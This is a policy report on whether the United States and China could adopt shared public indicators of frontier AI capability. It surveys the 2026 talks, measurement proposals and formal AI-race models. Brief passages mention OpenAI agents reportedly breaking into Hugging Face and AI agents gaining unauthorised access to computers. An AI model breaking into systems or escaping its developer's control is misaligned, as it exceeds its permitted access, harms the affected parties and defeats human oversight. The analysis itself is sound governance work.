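# Shared public indicators of national frontier AI capability

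## What a shared indicator is, and why the United States and China might want one

Many bodies publish figures on each country's progress in advanced artificial intelligence. Some test models and compare the scores. Others count chips and data centres, or combine patents, papers and investment into a national ranking. Each of these figures is an indicator, a regularly published measure that stands for something harder to observe, as an inflation rate stands for the changing cost of living. These indicators stand for a country's frontier AI capability. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date.

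A shared indicator is a measure that rival governments accept as a fair basis for discussion, whoever produces it. By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had announced none for AI, though several researchers had proposed that they adopt some.

A shared indicator depends in large part on whether outsiders can access the models it covers. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A tester in Beijing can therefore run an American open-weight model on her own machines and repeat a test as often as she likes, and a tester in Washington can do the same with a Chinese one. With a closed model, outsiders have only the access the company sells or grants, which is sometimes none. The American company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it, according to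 TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A country's strongest model may therefore be unavailable to foreign testers for a while.

### Inputs, performance and use

Input measures cover the chips, money, skilled people and training compute that go into making AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Performance measures cover what finished models can do on tests. Ideally these are held-out tests, whose questions the testers keep from developers so that nobody can tune a model to them. Dated scores also show the capability lag, the number of months between one country reaching a level of performance and another reaching it. Measures of use cover how many firms, officials and ordinary people use AI, at home and abroad.

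Inputs are the easiest of these to count from a distance, since data centres are large and chip sales are recorded. They also give early warning, because a company has to buy the chips before it can train the model. But more skilled developers can build better models with the same chips, so a count of inputs is at best a rough forecast of capability. Test scores measure something much closer to what governments worry about, though each score covers only one model on one set of questions. Use matters most for the economy, but it is a poor guide to the most dangerous thing a country's best model can do, because only a few hundred people may ever have run that model.

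These measures can give very different answers about the same country. At a Wall Street Journal event in Washington, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, put American AI just three to six months ahead of China's, the Miami Herald reported. In November 2026 he said China was "probably many years behind" in trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two estimates are compatible because the first describes models and the second describes chips, which are an input to models. Chinese commentators have judged the race partly by international reach. Asia Times (2026) reported their argument that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at a conference in Shanghai in July. Two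 governments could argue for years about who is ahead while each relied on accurate figures about different things.

### Three conditions

To achieve what its advocates want, an indicator must be public and describe countries, and both the United States and China must accept it.

An indicator is public if anyone can read the figure and see how its producers arrived at it. An intelligence agency's estimate of Chinese capability cannot serve as a shared indicator, even if it is better than any published number, because the Chinese government never sees it and so cannot correct it.

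Companies make AI models, so an indicator of national capability needs a rule for deciding which country a company's work counts for. The usual shortcut is to take the best model from any developer based in the country, but some cases are hard to classify. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, as AsiaOne reported. It is unclear whether that rented capacity should count as Chinese or as belonging to the country where the data centre stands. Beijing also blocked the American company Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders. A ranking by founders' origin and a ranking by ownership would assign that tool to different countries. A published rule can settle such cases, but the choice of rule affects the result, so both the United States and China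 have reason to care about it.

Acceptance requires officials on both sides to be willing to base their arguments on the figure rather than dispute it, even if neither government believes it is exactly right. The two governments need not produce the figure together, and a private institute, a university or an international body might do the counting. China does have a stated preference here, since its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. An American research group could publish all its data and still not win acceptance, because Chinese officials might distrust it for being American. Acceptance can also lapse, since either government can drop a figure when it becomes embarrassing.

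### Knowing the figure and knowing that the other side knows it

The case for a shared indicator rests on common knowledge, which means that each side knows something, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows it knows, and so on. If good figures exist, each government could read them privately, but that alone would not create common knowledge.

Suppose a testing institute finds that the best Chinese model trails the best American one by six months, and reports this to each government in a sealed letter that does not mention the other letter. Both governments now have the same correct figure, but neither knows that the other has it. American officials may fear that the Chinese put the gap at one month and are about to stake everything on a final push, so they speed up their own programme as a precaution. Chinese officials see this, suspect a secret breakthrough, and speed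 up too. Both governments are right about the gap, but they speed up because they are wrong about what the other side thinks.

Now suppose that the institute reads out the same figure with both delegations in the room. Nobody learns anything new about the gap, but the American fear no longer has a basis, because the Americans have watched the Chinese delegation hear "six months", and the Chinese know that they were watched.

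The example works only if both delegations believe the institute and each can see that the other does. If the Chinese delegates think the institute takes orders from Washington, it becomes common knowledge that a figure was announced, but not that the figure is accurate. Acceptance is therefore a separate condition from publication.

### Race pressure and misperception

Race pressure is a competitor's incentive to move faster or take less care because it expects its rival to get ahead otherwise. American officials talk openly in these terms. Treasury Secretary Bessent was reported in June as saying that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest (*US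 is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026, reprinted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks). Such rhetoric need not change policy, but there is some sign that race pressure does. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

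Misperception, a mistaken belief about a rival's strength or plans, adds to race pressure when it makes the rival look closer or more reckless than it is. How cautious officials think they can be depends partly on how large they believe the gap is. A two-year lead would leave room to delay a model for several months of safety testing, but a three-month lead, the bottom of Bessent's range, hardly would. Officials who act on the wrong number are either taking needless risks or being complacent. The hope is that shared indicators would give both sides more accurate beliefs and so remove the race pressure that comes from error. The worry is that a trusted figure showing a narrow gap would instead make both sides race harder, the follower because it thinks it can catch up and the leader because it fears being overtaken.

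Even an excellent indicator would not correct some misperceptions, because it measures capability and many of the disputes are about motive. For example, the two sides have interpreted their AI talks differently. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported in May that Bessent doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading the race. He took China's participation as a sign of American strength, while Chinese commentators described by Asia Times took the same talks as a sign of American fear. These readings could both be partly true, since a country can be ahead and still fear losing its lead, and agreement on a six-month lag would not settle which is right.

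### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI before the current round. In November 2023 the two governments recognised a need for formal talks, and six months later they met in Geneva. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) described the outcomes as modest. Later in 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little else followed.

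The current round of AI diplomacy began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced it, as Geopolitechs noted in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. According to TAG24, Bessent said at that point that he wanted a "protocol", particularly one to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments could work on that security problem without comparing their AI capabilities.

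The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. In July he expected the first meeting to try for "some basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model". This was only one analyst's forecast, but nothing else in the coverage came closer to the groundwork for an indicator, since nobody can compare two countries' frontier models without first agreeing which models count as frontier. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported plans for talks led by Bessent, the first official ones devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. On 21 September the Chinese state news agency Xinhua confirmed that the teams had met, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

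Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September, and its results included an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's version in the seventh of its eight items: a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same content but calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Neither Xinhua's eight items nor the quoted passage mentions measuring, comparing or jointly tracking capability.

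The United States and China use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and on that reasoning it is a new label for the same technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept its own. The difference matters because the two governments would have to settle their wording before they could publish a shared number.

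The incident channel would carry news of particular events, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, whereas an indicator would track general levels of capability. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then would need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A shared indicator that drew on company data would face much the same requirements, so a working channel might make one easier to build. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He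 still saw the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure.

American officials have spoken in favour of limited openness. During earlier talks on notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, Bessent stressed the importance of more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to Infostart's Hungarian report *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). He went further on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Of everything the two governments have proposed, this exchange comes closest to a shared indicator, but they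 could share advice on testing without revealing any scores. Common methods would still be useful, because results from two laboratories are comparable only if the laboratories test in similar ways.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, and the American side had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.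 VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. None of the reports from Shenzhen mentions the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had forecast nine days before the meeting.

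Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. AsiaOne listed tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting.

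## Proposals for a common picture of AI progress

Neither government's account of the September 2026 summit mentions measuring AI progress, but researchers in both countries have suggested what the two sides might measure or share with each other. Some proposals specify the data, who would produce it and who would read it. Most leave out how often it would be published, which is a serious gap because an indicator has to appear regularly.

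### Governments that measure AI for themselves

The oldest proposal, from Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concerns individual governments. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they argued that governments should build a permanent capacity to measure AI, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. They thought governments were learning about AI mostly by convening experts, which was too slow for a technology that kept catching officials off guard.

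Under their proposal, governments would test AI products already on sale for bias, robustness and dangerous uses. They would also count research papers by field and country, follow scores on widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), estimate from published papers how much computing a given result took, and track who controls the talent, chips and data. Some of this was easy even in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index had counted preprints (papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal) and found that 31.7% of those on AI in 2020 concerned computer vision. Such a count shows where researchers are putting their effort, but it is weak evidence of who has the best model.

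Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of figures, and used facial recognition as their example. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems and found that performance varied with people's gender and skin type. The following year the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found similar disparities. Both audits measured systems at a single date, but companies update their systems all the time, so a government would have to keep testing to know how they currently perform.

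Under this plan, the government sets the questions and keeps the core datasets and indexes, while universities and contractors do some of the work. Think tanks and universities already compare countries, but they lack a government's access to data, and a project that depends on one institute may not last. A robotics contest run by Amazon illustrates the second problem. Amazon held it every year from 2015 to 2017 to test how well robots could pick items and stow them on shelves, then reportedly ended it because progress was slower than the company had hoped. This ended a source of data on robots' progress, which is useful even when progress is slow.

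They think comparing countries could help diplomacy, for instance by revealing research clusters that span two countries. But the information is mainly for the home government, which might gain "a strategic edge" from it, and some of the security monitoring would rely on classified data. If Washington and Beijing both adopted the plan in full, each would have a good picture of AI based on its own definitions, and neither would have to share it with the other. Misperception might still fall because each side's private estimate would improve, but neither estimate would become common knowledge.

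### How much AI research AI does

Whittlestone and Clark also assumed that governments would see only what an ordinary customer could see, and did not want officials to have privileged access to company information. That was more reasonable in 2021, when companies published much more. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020, and in 2022 Google published its findings on how computing, data and design affect a model's capability. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites both as examples of norms that the industry has since abandoned.

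Frontier AI companies have begun to use their own models for AI research, much of it out of public view. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of these companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories did not define the pacing mechanisms, but any such mechanism would presumably need a measure of how fast research is progressing.

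IFP answered the letter with 23 recommendations, and the first is a proposal for such measures. Companies and industry bodies would publish them voluntarily, for anyone to read. Some of the figures describe AI in general, such as how well internal models handle long and messy tasks. Others describe a company's own research:

- how its number of human research staff and its use of AI for research change over time;
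- how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with experiments that people designed;
- how often a person reviews the AI's work or steps in, for each type of task;
- how far the models it uses internally are ahead of the ones it sells.

IFP also wants companies to publish their risk management practices, incidents, and the documents describing how they want their models to behave. In this recommendation, IFP does not specify how often companies should publish them.

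These measures would give earlier warning than test scores. Two companies might have equally good models today while AI does most of the research at one and little of it at the other, and an observer would want to know that before the next models came out. But IFP cautions that even full automation might only keep the current trend going, for example because experiments still have to wait for chips or because each further research effort yields less. Some figures are also ambiguous on their own. A company that cuts its research staff may have automated their work or may be short of money.

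Anthropic has already published measurements of this kind for its own models. IFP reports that in a long-running experiment, these models came to outperform people, given a fixed amount of time, at speeding up the training of AI models. In a separate project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement, while two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days achieved 23%. The second result is striking, but the comparison group was only two people, and Anthropic was measuring its own product.

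Independent measurements of AI progress sometimes differ from companies' own. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models put AI capability on a steeper trendline. As of August 2026, the independent research institute Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up in its data. The two may be measuring different things. Still, a Chinese official who saw only Anthropic's figure would get a more alarming impression than one who saw only Epoch's.

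IFP opposes a legal duty to publish the automation figures, but it wants Congress to legislate on risk management and incidents, and it points to bills already introduced there. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill sets a timetable, which the voluntary disclosures lack, but its summaries could not serve as a shared indicator because they would be confidential.

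The plan also treats the two countries unequally. Beijing could read everything the American companies published. IFP thinks this is manageable because leading companies in both countries probably know the industry-wide technical facts already, and because the plan would let companies withhold cutting-edge breakthroughs. To learn about Chinese AI, IFP wants American intelligence agencies to spy more on Chinese regulators, lab executives and lab computer systems, and to pass warnings to senior officials. It also wants tighter chip controls and other measures that might stretch the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. A Chinese official would have good reason to see the whole package as a way to compete with China, even if the published numbers were honest.

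Publishing may be worthwhile even if China shares nothing in return. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has said that honestly showing what Americans observe and what they are doing about it is "a huge way to influence China". The Center for American Progress quotes her in support of a technical briefing for Chinese officials on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The argument is stronger for sharing evidence of danger than for sharing capability scores. Evidence that a model escaped its developer's control gives both governments a reason to be careful, but evidence that American research is speeding up may just encourage China to move faster.

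### Figures exchanged between governments

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and exchange updates on their internal AI capabilities. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hopes this would build the diplomatic foundation for a later verification regime and help each country judge whether its rival was close to building something catastrophically dangerous.

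Barnett's proposal is the closest of these to a data exchange, in which states agree to give each other figures about their own activities. He mentions "updates", so he evidently means more than one exchange, but he doesn't say how often they would happen or whether the public would see any of the figures. A private exchange would not meet the requirement that a shared indicator be public, though it might still create common knowledge between the two governments.

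Data on AI chips would be easier to check than data on model capabilities. The vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Satellite images, records of electricity infrastructure and supply-chain paperwork could therefore expose an obviously incomplete list, although chips in military facilities would be harder to find. Satellite images cannot show what an unreleased model can do, so Washington and Beijing would have to take each other's word for it.

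It is also unclear what a capability update would contain. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that their results are hard to translate into levels of risk. Governments can also share only what they know, and he thinks a dangerous model could currently be trained and released without officials learning that it existed. He therefore wants each government to start by requiring its own developers to report their capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware. Governments could go further and place permanent inspectors inside the companies, on the model of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

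The agreement that Barnett ultimately has in mind is much more demanding. He drafted it with colleagues at the same institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It includes a staged version that starts from present conditions and builds up to the full agreement. In the full version, states would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

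To enforce this, states would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain tracking, intelligence work and inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. The authors concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Indicators and treaty verification

Those inspections are a form of verification, which means checking whether a state is keeping a specific promise. An indicator is less demanding because it only has to give a fair idea of how far a country's AI has advanced, and no state needs to have promised anything.

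Training compute can serve both as a public indicator and as the basis for a treaty limit, but a treaty needs much more accurate figures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If someone had underestimated this by a factor of five and published 8 × 10²³, the figure would still be informative as a rough indicator of the scale of Chinese training. Under a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴, however, the same error would make a clear violation look like a legal training run.

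An indicator can also omit secret projects, as long as its readers know that it does, whereas verification is largely meant to find them. Verification may even require proof that a model has been deleted, which Barnett regards as an unsolved problem. The parameters of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a small portable hard drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rival that no copies remained.

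Verification therefore needs extensive cooperation from the rival and technology that is still immature. Barnett says that methods for monitoring chips must get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. IFP proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, help lead a consortium with industry to develop them, and that a fully verifiable data centre be built as a demonstration. It also suggests that American and Chinese officials start discussing which methods to use and whether the two countries or a third party should do the auditing. Indicators can start much sooner, and a government unwilling to admit inspectors might still publish a list of data centres. If a treaty came later, that list would be one of the first things inspectors would check.

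### Agreeing on terms before numbers

The most detailed Chinese proposal is for a shared vocabulary of AI risk. It comes from Liu Chong, who directs a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Choi (최) relayed Liu's argument from the South China Morning Post in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* on 30 September 2026, days after Xi's visit to Washington. Liu wants governments, companies and researchers in China and the United States to share a set of risk terms and standards. These would define how much independent action by an AI counts as dangerous autonomy, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should make developers slow or stop training.

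Liu would rather begin with a system that adjusts the level of response as the risk changes than with fixed red lines, because he thinks the technology is moving too fast for anyone to draw those lines clearly. He says neither country would have to share core technology or model parameters, or copy the other's industrial policy. Competition could intensify while this minimum of cooperation continued.

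Liu's proposal is not yet an indicator, because it contains no figures and names no body to produce them. But his response levels would need one, since the two governments can't react differently at different levels of autonomy unless somebody measures autonomy and both sides believe the measurement. If they defined autonomy by how long a model can work on a task without human help, testers in each country could run the same test and compare results. An agreed scale of danger might also be easier for the governments to discuss than a ranking of countries, because it would not directly rank them. It would still give some indication of who is ahead, because the models that can do the most harm are often the most capable in general.

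A count of AI incidents depends heavily on how an incident is defined. In the VOA article on the planned incident channel, two American experts suggested different triggers for a notification. Paul Triolo gave the example of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The same year's events might produce a large count under Triolo's definition and a count close to zero under Chan's.

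In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li Yan (李豔), another CICIR expert, suggests that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme-risk scenarios together. Li, who heads the institute's work on technology and cybersecurity, also suggests that they could exchange experience. China could offer its practice in regulating algorithms and AI agents, and the United States its practice in deploying frontier models safely and sharing information between government and business. These measures would not produce a regular indicator of AI capability.

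Unofficial groups have been working on vocabulary for years. Xiao (肖), Sun (孙) and colleagues (2026) write in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019. Each side also issued three reports of its own on AI terms. So the work is possible, but Liu is asking for terms that both governments and their companies would use.

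The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, made a similar suggestion before the September talks. It wanted the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, as distinct from ordinary competition, a distinction it took from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. It also proposed a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations, in which each side would explain how it uses testing and restrictions. The group would look into a Chinese idea of "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. Joint testing is the Chinese suggestion most likely to produce a number that both sides accept, because testers from both countries would see the same model take the same test, though the think tank says the group would first have to explore what the idea means.

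Each side wants the other to disclose first. Liu argues that American companies should lead in disclosing risks because so many of their best models are closed. The CCTV post demanded that Washington investigate companies like Anthropic and submit them to outside audits before asking China to disclose anything. The Center for American Progress replies that much of this is already happening, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. This reply is weakest on the White House's framework for controlling model releases, which Washington can hardly offer Beijing as a common testing standard while the administration keeps it secret.

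In the table, a proposal needs the rival's cooperation if it could not work without it.

| Proposal | Data | Producer | Is the rival's cooperation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark: government monitoring | Tests of products on sale, benchmark scores, paper counts, shares of talent, chips and data | Each government, with universities and contractors | No |
| IFP: company disclosure | Research automation, internal capabilities, incidents | AI companies and industry bodies | No for American figures; yes for matching Chinese ones |
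| Barnett: reciprocal sharing | Data-centre locations, updates on internal capabilities | Both governments | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues: agreement to halt | Chip locations and use, training runs above 10²² FLOP | Coalition inspectors, intelligence agencies and police | Yes, including access for inspectors |
| Liu Chong: common risk terms | Definitions and response levels, no figures | Governments, companies and researchers in both countries | Yes |
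| Li Yan: notification and exercises | Notices of major incidents, lessons from joint exercises | Both governments | Yes |
| Center for American Progress: working group | Accounts of each side's testing and restrictions | Officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations | Yes |

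## What formal models say about information in a race

A trusted measure of the gap between American and Chinese AI capability might calm the two countries, or it might make both race harder. Economists and political scientists have studied similar contests with formal models, which describe a situation in simplified mathematics so that anyone can work out what follows from the assumptions. These models show which facts the measure's effect depends on, but they cannot predict what either government will do.

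### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four quantities:

- capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely;
- safety (s) runs from 0, no precautions at all, to 1, complete safety;
- enmity (e) runs from 0, where a team does not mind who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster;
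- µ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Safety runs from 0 to 1, so a team that drops every precaution gains at most one point. Capability ranges from 0 to µ. If µ is 4, that point rarely makes up for a lack of capability, but if µ is 0.5, a weak team that skips precautions can beat a stronger, careful one. The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, where e is the team's loss from a rival winning safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

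Suppose two teams know each other's capability, which is 1.0 for the leader and 0.9 for the laggard, and their enmity is 0.5. If both were completely safe, the leader would win and the laggard's payoff would be 0.5. But the laggard could cut its safety to 0.89, win narrowly, and raise its expected payoff to 0.89. The leader would then have to cut its own safety slightly to regain the lead, and the laggard would undercut it again.

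This stops when the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. To beat a leader with safety s, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − 0.1. That is worth doing only while s − 0.1 is more than 0.5s, the value to the laggard of letting the leader win. The two are equal at s = 0.2, so the leader ends up with a safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

If the laggard's capability is 0.6, it has to set its safety below s − 0.4 to win. That stops being worthwhile at s = 0.8, so the chance of disaster is only 20%. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a gap of 0.5 or more, this leader could be completely safe and still win. If the enmity were 1 instead, the chance of disaster in the two examples would be 90% and 60%.

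### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public case with two others. In the no-information case, teams do not even know their own capability. In the private case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's.

With no information, both teams choose the same safety, so each expects to win half the time. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning, but it also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety of µ/(2e), again capped at 1. Neither team knows whether it is weak or whether the race is close, so neither has a special reason to take extra risk.

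When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has little to lose by cutting corners on safety, because its recklessness harms it only if it wins, and it seldom does. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its own capability divided by 1 + e. The stronger team still wins, so the dangerous races are those in which both teams are weak.

When teams' capabilities are public, close races are the dangerous ones, even if both teams are strong. As µ, the importance of capability, grows, the probability of a close race falls in proportion to 1/µ, while the probability of a race between two weak teams falls in proportion to 1/µ². So when capability matters a lot, most of the remaining danger comes from near ties, which teams can recognise only if they know each other's capability.

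The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The paper's abstract states without qualification that danger increases as teams know more. The last two rows do not fit that claim. The body of the paper qualifies it, stating that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer under the model's formulas until µ reaches about 1.7.

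This matters because the real choice is between private and public knowledge. The no-information case is the safest in every row, but AI companies test their own models and will not stop. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. That is still partly true of the most advanced systems people imagine, but much less true of next year's model.

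### Adding luck

The original model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this assumption with a lottery in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. It keeps the original payoffs and three information cases, and applies the model to two states.

A parameter m, called decisiveness, controls how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. Suppose two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of its safety. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to just over 52%. If m is 6, it rises to about 65%, and if m is 20, to 88%. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

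Publication looks better when m is lower and luck plays a larger part in the race. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6, and safer below that. Two evenly matched rivals have little reason to cut corners if doing so barely changes their odds of winning, so the danger of a known near tie falls quickly as m falls. Under private information, the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and their behaviour changes more slowly as m falls.

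Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, or when the new technology refines an old one. On that view, publishing capabilities helps at first and becomes harmful later. They give four historical cases, including the American overestimate of Soviet missiles in the 1950s. They picked one for each combination of small or large gap and private or public information, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

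AI's position on this scale is unclear. Training a larger model by a known method looks like refinement, which suggests a high m. But nobody has measured m, and the model assumes that both states know it and agree on it. According to the paper, a state might cut corners merely because it believes its rival thinks small leads are decisive. Publishing the capability gap would not correct that belief.

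### How well the race models fit AI

Companies choose most of the precautions in AI development, and the United States alone has several leading companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner's safety depends on the gap between the top two teams. If both are American, the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one doesn't directly affect the winner's safety. A national figure matters mainly through governments, which can require precautions or decline to, as President Trump did in September, citing American leadership. Extra companies also make a near tie at the top more likely. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk in the public case from 67% to 83%.

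The AI race also may not end with one winner. Companies release new models every few months, and a laggard's model can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their formal model so that the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. This raises the risk under all three information conditions, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. But if coming second is only slightly worse than coming first, what the model calls enmity is low, and everyone is more careful. They give the example of a new fighter jet, for which even bitter rivals would be unlikely to take extreme risks. Perhaps the largest disagreement behind the debate is whether AI is more like the jet or the atomic bomb, and capability scores cannot resolve it.

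The models also assume that the teams know the gap exactly, in the same units as safety. The public figures are rough and given in months, so converting them requires an estimate of how many months a developer would save by dropping its precautions. If the saving is twelve months, a guess used only for illustration, Treasury Secretary Bessent's estimate of a three-to-six-month American lead becomes a gap of 0.25 to 0.5. With an enmity of 0.5 in Armstrong and colleagues' public case, the chance of disaster is 50% at three months and zero at six. These percentages are not forecasts, but they show that an error of three months, which is small for AI measurement, could change the conclusion completely. An indicator of the gap would be much more useful alongside an estimate of how much time precautions take.

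### Private information, promises and inspection

Race models leave out bargaining. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, when both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on the outcome beforehand. One of his answers is that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it.

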